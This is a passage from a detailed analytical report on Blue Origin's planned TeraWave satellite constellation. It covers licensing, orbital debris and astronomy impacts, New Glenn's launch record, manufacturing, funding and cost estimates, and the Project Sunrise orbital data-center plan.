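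Blue Origin applied under Part 25, and the FCC's order has a separate chapter on the transition to Part 100. TeraWave's deadlines will depend on that chapter's provisions and on whether Blue Origin is in a round. If it missed the July cut-off, it could presumably join a yearly round, but it would rank behind the networks in the third round.

### Close neighbors and dead satellites

Advanced Television's *Blue Origin to build TeraWave constellation* noted that TeraWave's LEO shells, at 520 to 540 km, would be close to Starlink's. Some of the shells could overlap, because in 2022 the FCC licensed 7,500 Starlink satellites for altitudes of 525, 530 and 535 km.

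At this height a satellite moves at about 7.6 km per second, so two that cross at a right angle approach each other at almost 11 km per second. A collision would destroy both and scatter debris through the shells. Operators avoid this by exchanging precise positions and moving satellites out of the way. SpaceX reported about 145,000 avoidance maneuvers in the six months to May 2025. Blue Origin and SpaceX would have to decide in advance whose satellite moves, because if both dodge, they can end up on a new collision course. The new FCC rules require operators to share data on where their satellites are.

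The overlap may shrink before TeraWave launches. ISS Tracker reported that SpaceX plans to lower some satellites from about 550 to 480 km, partly for safety, and that it may fly newer ones as low as 340 km. Other satellites would still pass through TeraWave's shells, such as Amazon's, which fly at about 590 to 630 km and have to come down at the end of their lives.

The FCC requires LEO operators to remove each satellite within five years of the end of its mission. At 530 km, drag from the thin air usually brings down even a dead satellite within several years, though the time depends on the Sun's activity and the satellite's size and weight. If 99% of TeraWave's LEO satellites left orbit as planned, about 53 of each generation would still fail and drift down through other constellations, unable to steer away from other objects.

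The 128 MEO satellites would orbit at 8,000 km and above, where there is no air to bring them down, so a dead one could stay there for thousands of years. SES's broadband satellites fly near TeraWave's lowest shell, and the GPS, Galileo and GLONASS navigation satellites are also within TeraWave's range of altitudes. Blue Origin would have to move its old satellites to storage orbits that stay clear of all of these. An FCC application has to include a debris plan, but press accounts say little about TeraWave's.

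No objection to TeraWave itself had come to light by early December. The best-known complaints about Blue Origin's satellites concern Project Sunrise, which would have almost ten times as many satellites as TeraWave. Forrester (2026) reported in *NASA objects to Blue Origin’s 51,600 satellites* that NASA was worried about the safety of astronauts and science missions. NASA said it had filed similar comments on other large constellations, so its concerns are not specific to Project Sunrise, though it has less reason to worry about TeraWave's 5,408 satellites.

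### Effects on astronomy

The American Astronomical Society (2026), which represents over 8,500 astronomers, has asked the FCC to reject Project Sunrise because of large constellations' effect on astronomy and the night sky. TeraWave would add to the problem on a smaller scale. Satellites reflect sunlight and leave bright streaks on telescope images, and the brightest can spoil parts of the image beyond the streak.

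A satellite directly overhead at 530 km stays in sunlight until the Sun is about 23° below the horizon. Near the equator, the Sun reaches that point about an hour and a half after sunset. North of about 44°, the Sun never gets that low in midsummer, so some TeraWave satellites would be visible all night. The MEO satellites would be in sunlight for most of every night, but one at 8,000 km would look about 230 times fainter than the same satellite at 530 km.

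Astronomers ask operators to keep satellites fainter than magnitude 7, slightly too faint to see without a telescope. Whether TeraWave's satellites would meet this target depends on their size, shape and coating. Blue Origin has not published these details, but satellites with enough power for fast radio links tend to need large solar panels.

Radio telescopes are sensitive to the signals themselves. When the FCC considered opening more frequencies between 12.7 and 114.25 GHz to satellites, a range that includes all of TeraWave's main bands, the American Astronomical Society (2025) backed the comments of the National Radio Astronomy Observatory. TeraWave's downlink to customers would stop at 42 GHz, 0.5 GHz below a band where astronomers observe silicon monoxide around old stars. Its gateway downlink would end at 76 GHz, where another astronomy band begins. Blue Origin would need good filters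 on every satellite to keep its signals from spilling into these bands.

The gateways would transmit at 81 to 86 GHz, a band that radio telescopes also use. Blue Origin can largely avoid interfering with them by building its gateways far from observatories or behind mountains. Interference from satellites is harder to avoid because they pass over every telescope within reach of their orbits. The operator has to redirect or switch off their beams during each pass.

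## Building, launching and paying for 5,408 satellites

Even with a license to operate TeraWave, Blue Origin would have to build, launch and pay for 5,408 satellites. By December 2026 it had chosen a factory site and raised more than $10 billion, but its rocket had not flown since April.

### The factory in Texas

In early October 2026 Blue Origin chose Hutto, a town near Austin, Texas, for Constellation Park, a manufacturing campus of 1.3 million square feet (about 120,000 square meters). The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott announces Blue Origin expansion in Hutto* (2026) puts the investment at $554.8 million. The campus will make hardware for TeraWave and for the Quartz ground stations, according to Shoop's *Blue Origin to bring 2,000 jobs to Hutto* (2026). TMTPost's *蓝色起源将在得州建设130万平方英尺制造园区*, a Chinese news brief, also lists solar arrays and avionics, the electronics that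 control a satellite. The choice of Hutto largely answers the question Kratos raised in January about whether TeraWave's satellites would come from Amazon's factory or a new one.

We had found no opening date or planned output for the Hutto factory by early December. Production could start fairly soon, because Blue Origin will use existing buildings as well as new ones. Cheney Gamboa, Hutto's director of economic development, told Shoop in November that the company already had staff on site and was hiring. But Blue Origin expects to take ten years to create the 2,000 jobs it promised there, so the factory may operate well below its final rate at first.

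The table compares the rates TeraWave would need with those of the two companies that have built large broadband constellations in the United States. The TeraWave figures are calculations, not company targets.

| | Satellites per month |
|---|---|
| TeraWave, whole network in nine years | 50 |
| TeraWave, whole network in six years | 75 |
| TeraWave, replacing each LEO satellite after seven years | 63 |
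| TeraWave, replacing each LEO satellite after five years | 88 |
| Amazon Leo, average production since its factory opened in 2024 | About 33 |
| Starlink, average launches of its larger satellites since February 2023 | More than 180 |

Amazon built its 1,000th satellite in October, Jewett (2026) reported in *Amazon Hits 1,000 Sat Milestone; Blue Origin Bolsters Sat Manufacturing*. Amazon probably builds faster now than its average, since new factories start slowly. Blue Origin would have to beat that average but could finish TeraWave at less than half of SpaceX's pace. That pace seems achievable for a company with enough money and time, although TeraWave's satellites would use less common radio equipment than Amazon's or SpaceX's.

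LEO satellites typically last five to seven years, so even after completing the network, Blue Origin would have to build 63 to 88 a month to replace old ones.

Amazon's experience also suggests that the bottleneck may be launches rather than the factory. When Amazon finished its 1,000th satellite, only 396 were in orbit, and most of the others were waiting for rockets. Blue Origin could also end up with satellites filling a warehouse in Texas because it has too few flights from Florida.

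### New Glenn's record

The current version of New Glenn is called the 7x2 because it has seven engines on its first stage, or booster, and two on its second. The booster is designed to land on a ship and fly again, while each second stage flies only once. New Glenn has flown three times:

| Date | Payload | Result | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Prototype for the Blue Ring vehicle | Reached the planned orbit | Failed to land |
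| 13 November 2025 | NASA's ESCAPADE Mars probes | Success | Landed |
| 19 April 2026 | AST SpaceMobile's BlueBird 7 | Orbit too low, satellite lost | Flew for the second time |
| 28 May 2026 (engine test) | None on board | Exploded on the pad | Destroyed |

On New Glenn's first flight, Blue Origin reached orbit but lost the booster as it tried to land, according to Janes. The second flight's booster, Never Tell Me The Odds, landed safely. Blue Origin planned to reuse it on the third flight, according to ISS Tracker's *Blue Origin to reuse New Glenn booster on next launch*. The third flight took place 157 days after the second.

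The third flight carried BlueBird 7 for AST SpaceMobile, a Texas company whose satellites connect directly to ordinary phones. Chief executive Dave Limp later wrote, as quoted by The Space Review, that one of the second stage's two BE-3U engines had produced too little thrust during its second burn. The satellite ended up too low for its small thrusters to save it, and AST SpaceMobile said it would bring it down.

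The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, attributed the failure to a leak of very cold fluid that froze a hydraulic line. Blue Origin identified nine corrective actions, and the FAA closed the investigation and cleared New Glenn to fly again, according to ISS Tracker's *Blue Origin completes investigation into New Glenn launch failure*. A similar failure on a TeraWave launch could destroy about 40 satellites instead of one.

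Blue Origin was preparing for the fourth flight when the rocket exploded on 28 May during a static fire, a test in which engineers fire the engines while clamps hold the rocket to the pad. The flight was supposed to carry 48 Amazon Leo satellites as early as 4 June. The satellites were not on the rocket when it exploded, according to a correction in Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion* (2026).

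The explosion started at the main oxygen valve of a first-stage BE-4 engine, Limp explained in Blue Origin's *GS1-3 Hotfire Updates* (2026). Blue Origin designed a small valve change that it can make on existing engines, and expected to have the new parts by the end of August. The problem could also affect United Launch Alliance's (ULA) Vulcan rocket, which uses BE-4 engines too, according to the SpaceNews report quoted in AIAA's *Blue Origin Identifies BE-4 Valve as Cause of New Glenn Test Explosion* (2026). Amazon has bought launches on New Glenn and Vulcan, so the valve problem could delay its satellites on both rockets.

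The April failure and the May explosion were less than six weeks apart and had different causes in different stages of the rocket. That suggests the rocket still has several undiscovered faults. But Blue Origin found a specific cause for each, and neither required a new engine design.

### Repairing the pad

The explosion left Blue Origin without a working launch pad for New Glenn. It destroyed a lightning tower and the transporter-erector, which carried the rocket to the pad and raised it upright. The fuel and oxygen tanks, which take a long time to replace, survived.

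Blue Origin will roll the rocket out on its side, lift it upright with a crane and then place the satellites on top, rather than build a new transporter-erector. It had already been developing this method for the 9x4, a larger version of New Glenn. Limp said the method would also allow more frequent launches.

At the end of June, Blue Origin's chief executive, Limp, promised in *New Glenn Return to Flight* (2026) to fly again by the end of the year and listed the access tower among the structures "in good shape". Bower (2026) reported in *Blue Origin rebuilds tower at Cape Canaveral Space Force Base* that the company had rebuilt and restacked that tower by late October. The repair therefore seems to have been bigger than Limp's description implied.

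On 5 November Reuters reported that New Glenn's next flight had slipped to January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026). Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter and a memo in which Limp partly blamed summer weather. New Glenn had still not returned to flight when Blue Origin announced its funding on 7 December, according to GeekRadar.

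SpaceX had a similar accident in September 2016, when a Falcon 9 exploded on its pad during preparations for a static fire. SpaceX launched again four and a half months later from a different pad, but took about 15 months to return the damaged one to service. If New Glenn flies in January, Blue Origin will have repaired its pad in about eight months. That would be fast, but such a long interruption also shows how much the company needs the second pad it is building next door.

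SpaceX launched 18 Falcon 9 rockets in 2017, the year after its pad explosion. It had far more experience than Blue Origin, having already flown more than 25 times, but its recovery shows that a company can resume frequent launches soon after such an accident.

### How many launches TeraWave needs

The contract Amazon announced on 3 December is the best guide to how many broadband satellites fit on a New Glenn. It provides 120 launches for more than 5,000 satellites, or about 42 per launch. At that rate, TeraWave's 5,280 satellites in low Earth orbit would need about 126 launches.

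The average combines two rockets with different capacities. Amazon ordered 50 launches on the 7x2 and 70 on the 9x4, which has not flown yet. The 7x2 was due to carry 48 of Amazon's first-generation satellites in June, and the 9x4 could carry the equivalent of more than 70. If the same ratio holds for Amazon's larger new satellites, about 33 would fit on a 7x2 and 48 on a 9x4. With satellites of that size, TeraWave's LEO layer would need about 160 launches on the 7x2 or 110 on the 9x4.

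Blue Origin's announcement did not give the mass of TeraWave's satellites, which could be much lighter or heavier than Amazon's. According to the Luxembourg Space Agency's *Blue Origin*, the 7x2 can carry 45 tonnes to LEO. The next table assumes that 40 tonnes of this is available for satellites, with the rest for the structure that holds and releases them and for the climb to about 530 km. It also assumes that every New Glenn launch is for TeraWave.

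| Mass of one LEO satellite | Satellites per launch | Launches | Years at 12 per year | Years at 24 per year | Years at 50 per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kg | 80 | 66 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 950 kg | 42 | 126 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,500 kg | 26 | 204 | 17 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| 2,000 kg | 20 | 264 | 22 | 11 | 5.3 |

The satellites also have to fit under the nose cone, which is 7 m wide. Eighty satellites of 500 kg might be light enough for one launch but take up too much room. SpaceX solved this problem for Starlink by making the satellites flat so that they could be stacked.

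The rows with heavier satellites look more realistic than the first, because a satellite with several fast radio beams, laser links and enough solar panels to power them is unlikely to weigh only 500 kg. SpaceX's next generation of Starlink satellites, also designed for much higher capacity, should weigh around 2 tonnes each.

The 128 MEO satellites would need separate launches because they fly much higher. The 7x2 can carry 13 tonnes to the elongated orbit from which satellites usually climb to geostationary orbit. If it can carry about the same mass toward MEO, it could take six satellites of 2 tonnes or three of 4 tonnes. The MEO layer would then need 22 to 43 launches. It could need fewer if the rocket can carry more to the lowest shells, which take less energy to reach, or if it uses the third stage that Blue Origin introduced for New Glenn in November.

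The two layers together would need roughly 150 to 170 launches if each LEO launch carried 42 satellites, Amazon's average. Some launches would probably fail, and at a 95% success rate, the LEO layer alone would need about 133 launches instead of 126.

Satellites also wear out while the company is still launching others. At 12 launches a year with 42 satellites each, Blue Origin would add 504 a year. If each lasted seven years, the LEO layer could never have more than about 3,500 working satellites. At 24 launches a year, it could reach its full size if satellites lasted seven years, but would fall slightly short if they lasted five. About 24 launches a year, all for TeraWave, is therefore close to the minimum for the complete network.

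### How often New Glenn could fly

Blue Origin's launch forecasts have been far too optimistic. Limp expected six to eight New Glenn launches in 2025, but there were two, according to Fortune (2026). He then hoped for eight to 12 in 2026, but after the explosion and the delay to January, there will be one.

Falcon 9 first flew in 2010 and took until 2017 to pass 12 launches in a year. It passed 24 in 2020 and 50 in 2022. If New Glenn followed the same path from its first flight in 2025, it would pass 12 launches a year in 2032, 24 in 2035 and 50 in 2037. Blue Origin has some reason to expect faster progress, because SpaceX had to work out how to land and reuse boosters and did not have such large orders for broadband satellites in its early years.

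Blue Origin would also need enough boosters. If each one flew every 157 days, the interval between the second and third flights, it could fly a little more than twice a year, and 24 launches a year would require about ten boosters. If Blue Origin could prepare a booster in 30 days, two would be enough, though it would want spares.

Each launch also needs a new second stage. The company's $600 million factory in Florida will build them, according to Space Florida's *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces $600M Blue Origin Manufacturing Expansion, 500 High-Wage Jobs*. Blue Origin also plans a building near the pad for refurbishing boosters, which a spokesperson linked to "a higher launch cadence" in Trade and Industry Development's *Blue Origin to Construct Rocket Refurbishment Facility Near New Glenn Launch Pad*.

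These investments are Blue Origin's main answer to doubts about launch capacity. In April Limp said of the plan for eight to 12 launches, "We have plenty of hardware to do that." After the explosion, he said the company would keep building 7x2 rockets at the planned pace and store the stages until the pad was ready. In October Blue Origin described a system in Florida for building rockets, preparing satellites and quickly returning boosters to service.

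The answer is convincing on manufacturing, because the company can stockpile stages while it waits, but less convincing on reliability. Having "plenty of hardware" did not help in 2026, because one failed launch and one explosion used up most of the year. Extra stages are useful only if Blue Origin can find the remaining faults without destroying another pad.

### Who else wants the rocket

TeraWave would share New Glenn with several paying customers:

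| Customer | Known plans for New Glenn |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 24 launches for the first generation of Leo, then 120 more from 2029 |
| NASA and its partners | Moon landers, the VIPER rover and vehicles for astronauts |
| US Space Force | Seven national security launches, once New Glenn passes certification |
| Google | One launch for Project Suncatcher, its test of computing in orbit |
| TeraWave | Roughly 150 to 170 launches, by the calculation above |

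Amazon is under the most time pressure. The FCC's June 2026 decision gives it until July 2029 to finish its first generation of satellites. Its 24 existing New Glenn launches could carry 1,152 satellites at 48 per launch, about two-fifths of those it still had to launch as of October. Amazon would want those flights between 2027 and mid-2029, the same period in which Blue Origin plans to start deploying TeraWave.

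The new contract begins in 2029, so the competition would continue. TeraWave and Amazon together would need almost 300 launches, which would take about 12 years at 24 a year, or six years at 50. Those figures exclude launches for other customers and for replacement satellites.

The contract could also help TeraWave by giving Blue Origin steady income from New Glenn and a strong reason to build more stages and improve its pads, which would lower the cost of every launch. But Amazon says the deal includes "dedicated infrastructure" for its own satellites, so TeraWave may not be able to use all of the new capacity.

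NASA depends on New Glenn for its Moon program. The rocket is due to carry Blue Origin's Blue Moon cargo lander, including on a mission with VIPER, a rover that will look for ice, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin outlines return to flight logistics for its New Glenn rockets*. A larger version of the lander is meant to take astronauts to the surface. After the explosion, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said the agency had time "into 2027, before we're getting nervous". Blue Origin would find it hard to delay NASA's missions to launch its own satellites.

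The same is true of the military. In April 2025 the Space Force assigned Blue Origin seven national security launches worth about $2.4 billion. It is also paying the company $78.25 million to increase its capacity to prepare military satellites at Cape Canaveral, with the work due by 2028. There are few of these missions, but their customers can usually insist on a launch date.

Google's order adds only one flight for now (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*). AST SpaceMobile, which also needs rockets, started 2026 with seven satellites in orbit and hoped to launch as many as 60 during the year.

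Blue Origin could buy launches from other companies, as Amazon did when its own plans fell behind. But when Amazon signed its new contract, the whole industry was "struggling with rocket supply", according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Commits To 120 Additional New Glenn Launches* (2026). SpaceX has the most capacity, but it would be strange for Blue Origin to pay its main rival to launch a network partly meant to give New Glenn more launches.

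### The $10 billion

Blue Origin's first outside funding was reported in three stages, with slightly different figures. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the company was raising $10 billion at a valuation of $130 billion, not counting the new money. The investment firm Coatue was expected to provide about $4 billion, Bezos $2 billion, and large institutions the rest.

Blue Origin confirmed the funding round on 7 October, the same week it announced the Texas factory. Nexithon Technologies wrote at the time, in *Blue Origin's $10B Bet* (2026), that the company had already raised the money. On 7 December, Blue Origin announced that it had completed the round, raising more than $10 billion from investors including Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI.

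The December valuation of more than $140 billion was post-money, so it included the new investment, according to The News International's *Nvidia and OpenAI join Blue Origin's $10 billion raise* (2026). This is consistent with the July figure of $130 billion, since adding the $10 billion investment gives $140 billion. The new shares amount to about 7% of the company.

Investors are paying mainly for Blue Origin's potential growth. Nexithon Technologies puts Blue Origin's revenue at about $800 million in 2025 and says an internal forecast shows it exceeding $30 billion by 2030. Blue Origin has not published accounts that would confirm either number. If the 2025 figure is right, investors valued the company at about 175 times its annual revenue. To reach the forecast, revenue would have to roughly double every year for five years.

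TeraWave could produce little of the $30 billion by 2030. Even if customers at all 100,000 sites together paid enough to match Starlink's 2025 revenue of $10.6 billion, it would fall far short, and it could not serve them all until most of its satellites were in orbit. Launches and government contracts would have to supply the rest.

### What TeraWave might cost

The Amazon contract gives a rough price for a New Glenn launch. The deal could exceed $10 billion, according to the Ars Technica report summarized in Slashdot's *Amazon Breaks Its Own Record With Largest Launch Contract In History* (2026). At $10 billion, Amazon would pay about $83 million per launch and $2 million per satellite, though part of the money may be for the dedicated infrastructure. Blue Origin would pay only its own costs for TeraWave launches, but each would use a rocket it could have sold to someone else.

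The next table uses this price for its high estimate and $50 million per launch for its low estimate. The satellite prices are assumptions, chosen to show the project's scale.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,280 LEO satellites at $1 million or $3 million each | $5.3 billion | $15.8 billion |
| 128 MEO satellites at $20 million or $50 million each | $2.6 billion | $6.4 billion |
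| 148 or 169 launches | $7.4 billion | $14.0 billion |
| Texas factory | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Total | $15.9 billion | $36.8 billion |

The totals leave out engineering, gateways, customer terminals and failed launches. They would rise if the LEO satellites weighed much more than 950 kg each. The factory is only a small part of the cost, about $100,000 per satellite.

The new funding would therefore not pay for the whole network, even if Blue Origin spent all of it on TeraWave. Blue Origin also has to pay for the 9x4, the second pad, the second-stage factory and its Moon landers. Once the LEO layer was complete, replacing its satellites every seven years would cost about $1.7 billion to $3.8 billion a year on the same assumptions.

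Money is a less immediate obstacle than the rocket, partly because Blue Origin does not need it all at once. The company could pay for the first few hundred satellites out of its first outside funding round and use early customers to attract more funding. Limp expects the company to go public eventually, according to Seattle Flow's *Blue Origin raises over $10B in first outside funding round*. Bezos, who was the only investor until this round, put another $2 billion into it.

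### Could deployment begin in late 2027?

Blue Origin has promised only to begin deployment in the fourth quarter of 2027, which would take a single launch. It can meet that date only if New Glenn returns to flight early in the year and then flies reliably. Blue Origin also needs to get an FCC license, build and test the first batch of satellites, and find an available launch in a year when Amazon and NASA also want launches.

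The satellites could be ready in time if work on them started well before the announcement. Amazon launched its first production satellites about a year after opening its factory. If Blue Origin began setting up production in Hutto in October 2026 and moved at the same pace, it would launch its first satellites in about October 2027. It could also build the first satellites elsewhere.

Amazon and SpaceX tested prototypes in orbit before deploying their networks. SpaceX launched two in February 2018 and its first batch of 60 Starlink satellites 15 months later. Amazon launched two in October 2023 and its first production satellites 18 months later. Blue Origin would have needed prototypes in orbit by about mid-2026 to begin deployment in late 2027 after a similar interval. No report of Blue Origin prototypes in orbit had turned up by early December. The company could skip this step or count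 a launch of prototypes as the start of deployment, but building hundreds of satellites with new radio equipment before testing a few would be risky.

Blue Origin could therefore launch a few test satellites in late 2027, but regular launches of 40 or more satellites at a time are unlikely before 2028 or 2029. This schedule depends less on New Glenn's delay to January than on how often the rocket flies in the rest of 2027. If it flies no more than twice, as in 2025 and 2026, Blue Origin would have to put TeraWave ahead of customers who were already waiting when it announced the network.

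The later part of the schedule is harder to believe. If New Glenn flew 12 times in 2028, 18 times in 2029 and 24 times a year from 2030, and a third of those launches carried 42 TeraWave satellites each, about 1,430 would be in orbit by the end of 2032. Even that assumes much faster growth in launches than Falcon 9 achieved. The total is little more than half of the 2,704 satellites that the older FCC rules would require by April 2033 if the license came in April 2027. Caleb Henry's prediction of no significant launches before the 2030s may be slightly too pessimistic, but it fits the evidence better than a nearly complete network by then.

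Blue Origin could start serving customers before launching all 5,408 satellites. With about 600 in LEO, a site would have on average three satellites more than 25° above the horizon, enough for a basic service in many places, though with some gaps. Blue Origin could launch that many on 15 New Glenns. The first customers would have fewer satellites to choose from during rain and would probably get much less than 144 Gbps, but the company could learn whether anyone wants the service before paying for the other 4,680 LEO satellites.

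## TeraWave and data centers in orbit

Some observers suspected in January that Blue Origin wanted TeraWave partly for orbital data centers, which are computers on satellites that run on solar power and exchange data with the ground. On the day of the announcement, Berger (2026), in *Another Jeff Bezos company has announced plans to develop a megaconstellation*, cited unnamed sources who said Blue Origin had begun preliminary work on such data centers. Berger thought parts of them might eventually be combined with TeraWave and Amazon Leo. TechSpot's suggestion that TeraWave could carry the data centers' traffic came from this report. Saha asked whether the "logical progression" in the FCC application was leading to space data centers, but that phrase is very vague.

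Better evidence came from Jeff Bezos in October 2025. He predicted at a conference in Turin that companies would build gigawatt data centers in space within 10 to 20 years, according to Reuters' *Data centres in space?* (2025). A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Broadband Breakfast's *Bezos Predicts ‘Gigawatt Data Centers in Space’ as the Next Big Leap* (2025) quotes Bezos as saying that "giant training clusters" would be better in space because the solar power never stops.

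In December the Wall Street Journal reported that Blue Origin had been working on orbital data center technology for more than a year, according to Reuters' *Bezos' Blue Origin working on orbital data center technology, WSJ reports* (2025). SatNews' *Blue Origin Developing “Orbital Data Center”* (2025) reported that the company was also hiring engineers for an "Orbital Data Center". By January it was fairly clear that Blue Origin was working on both TeraWave and orbital data centers, but nobody outside the company could show that one project depended on the other.

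### Project Sunrise

On 19 March 2026, eight weeks after announcing TeraWave, Blue Origin asked the FCC for permission to launch up to 51,600 data center satellites. Blue Origin's *Application* (2026) calls the constellation Project Sunrise and describes plans to route its data to the ground through TeraWave "and other mesh backhaul networks". A backhaul network carries traffic between the edge of a system and its core, and in a mesh each satellite connects to several others.

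The satellites would fly in circular, sun-synchronous orbits at altitudes between 500 and 1,800 km. The plane of such an orbit turns about 1° a day, so it keeps the same angle to the Sun all year. The satellites would follow the line between day and night, where they rarely enter the Earth's shadow. Each orbital plane would hold 300 to 1,000 satellites, so the full constellation would have 52 to 172 planes.

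The satellites would exchange data with each other and with TeraWave by laser and use radio only for tracking and control. Blue Origin plans several versions with at least three antenna designs. It told the FCC that the design "is currently being matured", so it had not settled many details.

The application confirms that Blue Origin intends to use TeraWave for data centers in orbit, but does not show that this was the network's original purpose. TeraWave also has to serve companies, governments and data centers on the ground, and Blue Origin has not published how it would divide capacity between them and Project Sunrise. The words "other mesh backhaul networks" would also allow Sunrise to use another company's satellites, perhaps Amazon's, if TeraWave is late or full.

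GeekWire asked whether Blue Origin would work with Amazon's cloud business or compete with it. Blue Origin says Sunrise will serve "the broad AI data center market", which Amazon also serves. Amazon's investment in Blue Origin makes cooperation more plausible, but neither company has announced that they are working together on Sunrise.

### A question and its answer

Suppose an office worker in London asks a chatbot a question, and the model that will answer it runs on a Sunrise satellite. Blue Origin has published only an outline of the route, so some of these steps are assumptions:

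1. The question travels over the ordinary internet to a TeraWave gateway, which sends it up by radio to a LEO satellite. If the office has its own TeraWave terminal, the question can go straight up from the roof.
2. TeraWave satellites pass it along by laser until one of them has the right Sunrise satellite in range.
3. That TeraWave satellite sends the question to the Sunrise satellite, whose chips run the model and produce the answer piece by piece.
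4. The pieces return by laser to TeraWave, come down by radio to a gateway or to the office's terminal, and appear on the worker's screen.

If the lasers cover 3,000 km in total, the round trip takes about 24 milliseconds plus delays in the equipment. It would take at least 100 milliseconds through the lowest MEO satellites. Neither delay matters much for a chatbot, because a model that writes 50 tokens (words or parts of words) a second needs 10 seconds to write a 500-token answer.

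At 1,000 km, the computing satellite circles the Earth in 105 minutes, so during a long conversation it may end up on the other side of the planet from London. The network could keep reaching it through more laser links, which would add a delay of up to about 70 milliseconds each way. Or it could send the text of the conversation to a closer satellite and continue there. A conversation of 10,000 words is about 60 kilobytes, so sending it would be quick.

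TeraWave and Sunrise satellites would follow different orbits and usually stay in range of each other for only minutes at a time, so each would need spare laser terminals to avoid gaps. Their laser equipment also has to be compatible, which is easier if one company builds both constellations. This gives Blue Origin a practical reason to own the network that connects its computers.

### Which jobs suit the link

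If a million people each receive 50 tokens of text a second at 4 bytes per token, the total is about 1.6 Gbps, or about 1% of a 144 Gbps link. Real traffic would be heavier because every packet also carries addresses and other overhead. With 100 extra bytes for each token, the total would be about 42 Gbps, which would still fit on the link.

A terabyte of model parameters would reach orbit in 56 seconds at 144 Gbps. Each satellite could then pass the model on to its neighbors, so Blue Origin would not have to send it from the ground to each of the 51,600 satellites.

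Video is harder to deliver from orbit. If a million people each watched a 5 Mbps video that a model in orbit generated for them, the traffic would total 5 Tbps, enough to fill 35 links of 144 Gbps or most of one MEO satellite's capacity. Jobs that start with large amounts of data on the ground, such as searching a company's video archive, suit orbit poorly because the data has to be sent up first. But pictures from Earth observation satellites are already in space, and a computing satellite could analyze them and send down only the results.

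TeraWave looks much too large for Project Sunrise alone if Sunrise mainly produces text. Suppose each of Sunrise's 51,600 satellites generated a million tokens a second, about what one of the best racks of AI chips produced with a mid-sized model in late 2025. Together they would send about 1.7 Tbps, excluding overhead. TeraWave's LEO layer could deliver about 190 Tbps with just one 36 Gbps beam per satellite. Blue Origin must therefore expect either many customers on the ground or much heavier traffic from orbit than text.

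### Why training is different

The "giant training clusters" Bezos described would need another kind of network. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers spread it over many. During training, these chips exchange partial results many times per step, and all of them wait for the slowest connection.

On the ground, the chips in a rack sit centimeters apart. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, introduced in 2024, can send data to nearby chips at 900 gigabytes a second, or 7.2 Tbps. That is 50 times the speed of a TeraWave radio link and more than the 6 Tbps planned for a whole MEO satellite. If the chips had to exchange results through TeraWave, they would be idle most of the time.

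The satellites in a training cluster therefore need very fast links to each other. To make this possible, Google's Project Suncatcher team proposed a cluster of 81 satellites in a November 2025 design study, all within 1 km of the cluster's center and with neighbors only 100 to 200 m apart. At these distances little of the laser light is lost, so one pair of telescopes can carry many signals side by side. In the laboratory, the team reached 800 Gbps in each direction with a single pair of transceivers, though the design requires links of tens of terabits per second.

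Sunrise's satellites would be 43 to 171 km apart if Blue Origin spread them evenly around each orbital plane. That spacing suits separate jobs, such as answering questions from different users, much better than training one large model. Blue Origin could fly some of the satellites in tight groups, since its application gives only the number per plane.

TeraWave would then carry the training data up and the finished model down, which is the easy part. Fifteen trillion tokens of text, roughly what some large models were trained on in 2024, are about 60 terabytes and would take less than an hour to send at 144 Gbps.

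### Sunlight and no grid connection

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) explains that the main argument for computing in orbit is energy. Sunlight is stronger above the atmosphere than on the ground, and in the right orbit it is nearly constant. Google's study estimates that a solar panel there can produce up to eight times as much energy in a year as one on Earth. If panels turn 30% of sunlight into electricity, a satellite would need about 250 square meters of panels to generate 100 kilowatts (kW), and a gigawatt would take 2.5 square kilometers.

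Blue Origin adds that Sunrise would not need land, water for cooling or a grid connection. In many places, new data centers have to wait years to be connected to the grid. Another advantage, according to Forethought, is that orbital data centers don't yet face the same permit rules as those on Earth.

However, a permit is useful only to a company that can launch its satellites. SpaceX assumed in its FCC application that a computing satellite could provide 100 kW per tonne. At that ratio, satellites providing a gigawatt would weigh 10,000 tonnes and require 250 launches of the current New Glenn, each carrying 40 tonnes. At 24 launches a year, all for Sunrise, this would take more than ten years, while a gigawatt grid connection, though slow, rarely takes that long.

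SpaceX has a faster rocket program than Blue Origin and is still building data centers on the ground. In November its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company could add about 10 gigawatts of AI capacity on Earth in 2027, according to a headline in EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute Modules* (2026). If so, companies willing to pay for power on the ground will not run out of it soon.

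### Launch costs

Fortune (2026) called the technical and financial challenges "staggering", chiefly because launching hardware costs far more than building on Earth. Blue Origin argues in its application that running costs are lower in orbit, because free sunlight and the absence of land costs "fundamentally lower the marginal cost of compute capacity". It also says New Glenn will allow prices that were not possible before. Blue Origin gives no prices to support these claims.

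Electricity is a smaller part of the cost of AI than this argument implies. A kilowatt of chips that runs for five years uses about $3,700 of electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, including 20% extra for cooling. The chips cost very roughly $30,000, and they cost the same in orbit.

The next table compares the main costs other than chips, per kilowatt over five years. These are rough calculations, not company figures. The building on Earth costs $12,000 per kilowatt and lasts 15 years, so the table includes a third of that cost. The satellites are assumed to weigh 10 kg per kilowatt, the figure SpaceX used. The first orbital column uses the launch price of about $2,100 per kg implied by Amazon's New Glenn contract.

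| | On Earth | In orbit, New Glenn price | In orbit, launch at $200 per kg | Same, with satellites at half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $3,700 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | $4,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Satellite without its chips | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Launch | $0 | $21,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $7,700 | $31,000 | $12,000 | $7,000 |

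At New Glenn's present price, a data center in orbit would cost about four times as much as one on the ground. Google's study found that computing in orbit could become competitive on energy costs if launch prices fell to about $200 per kg, which Google thought possible by the mid-2030s. The table suggests that orbital data centers would need both cheap launches and satellites much cheaper than today's broadband satellites.

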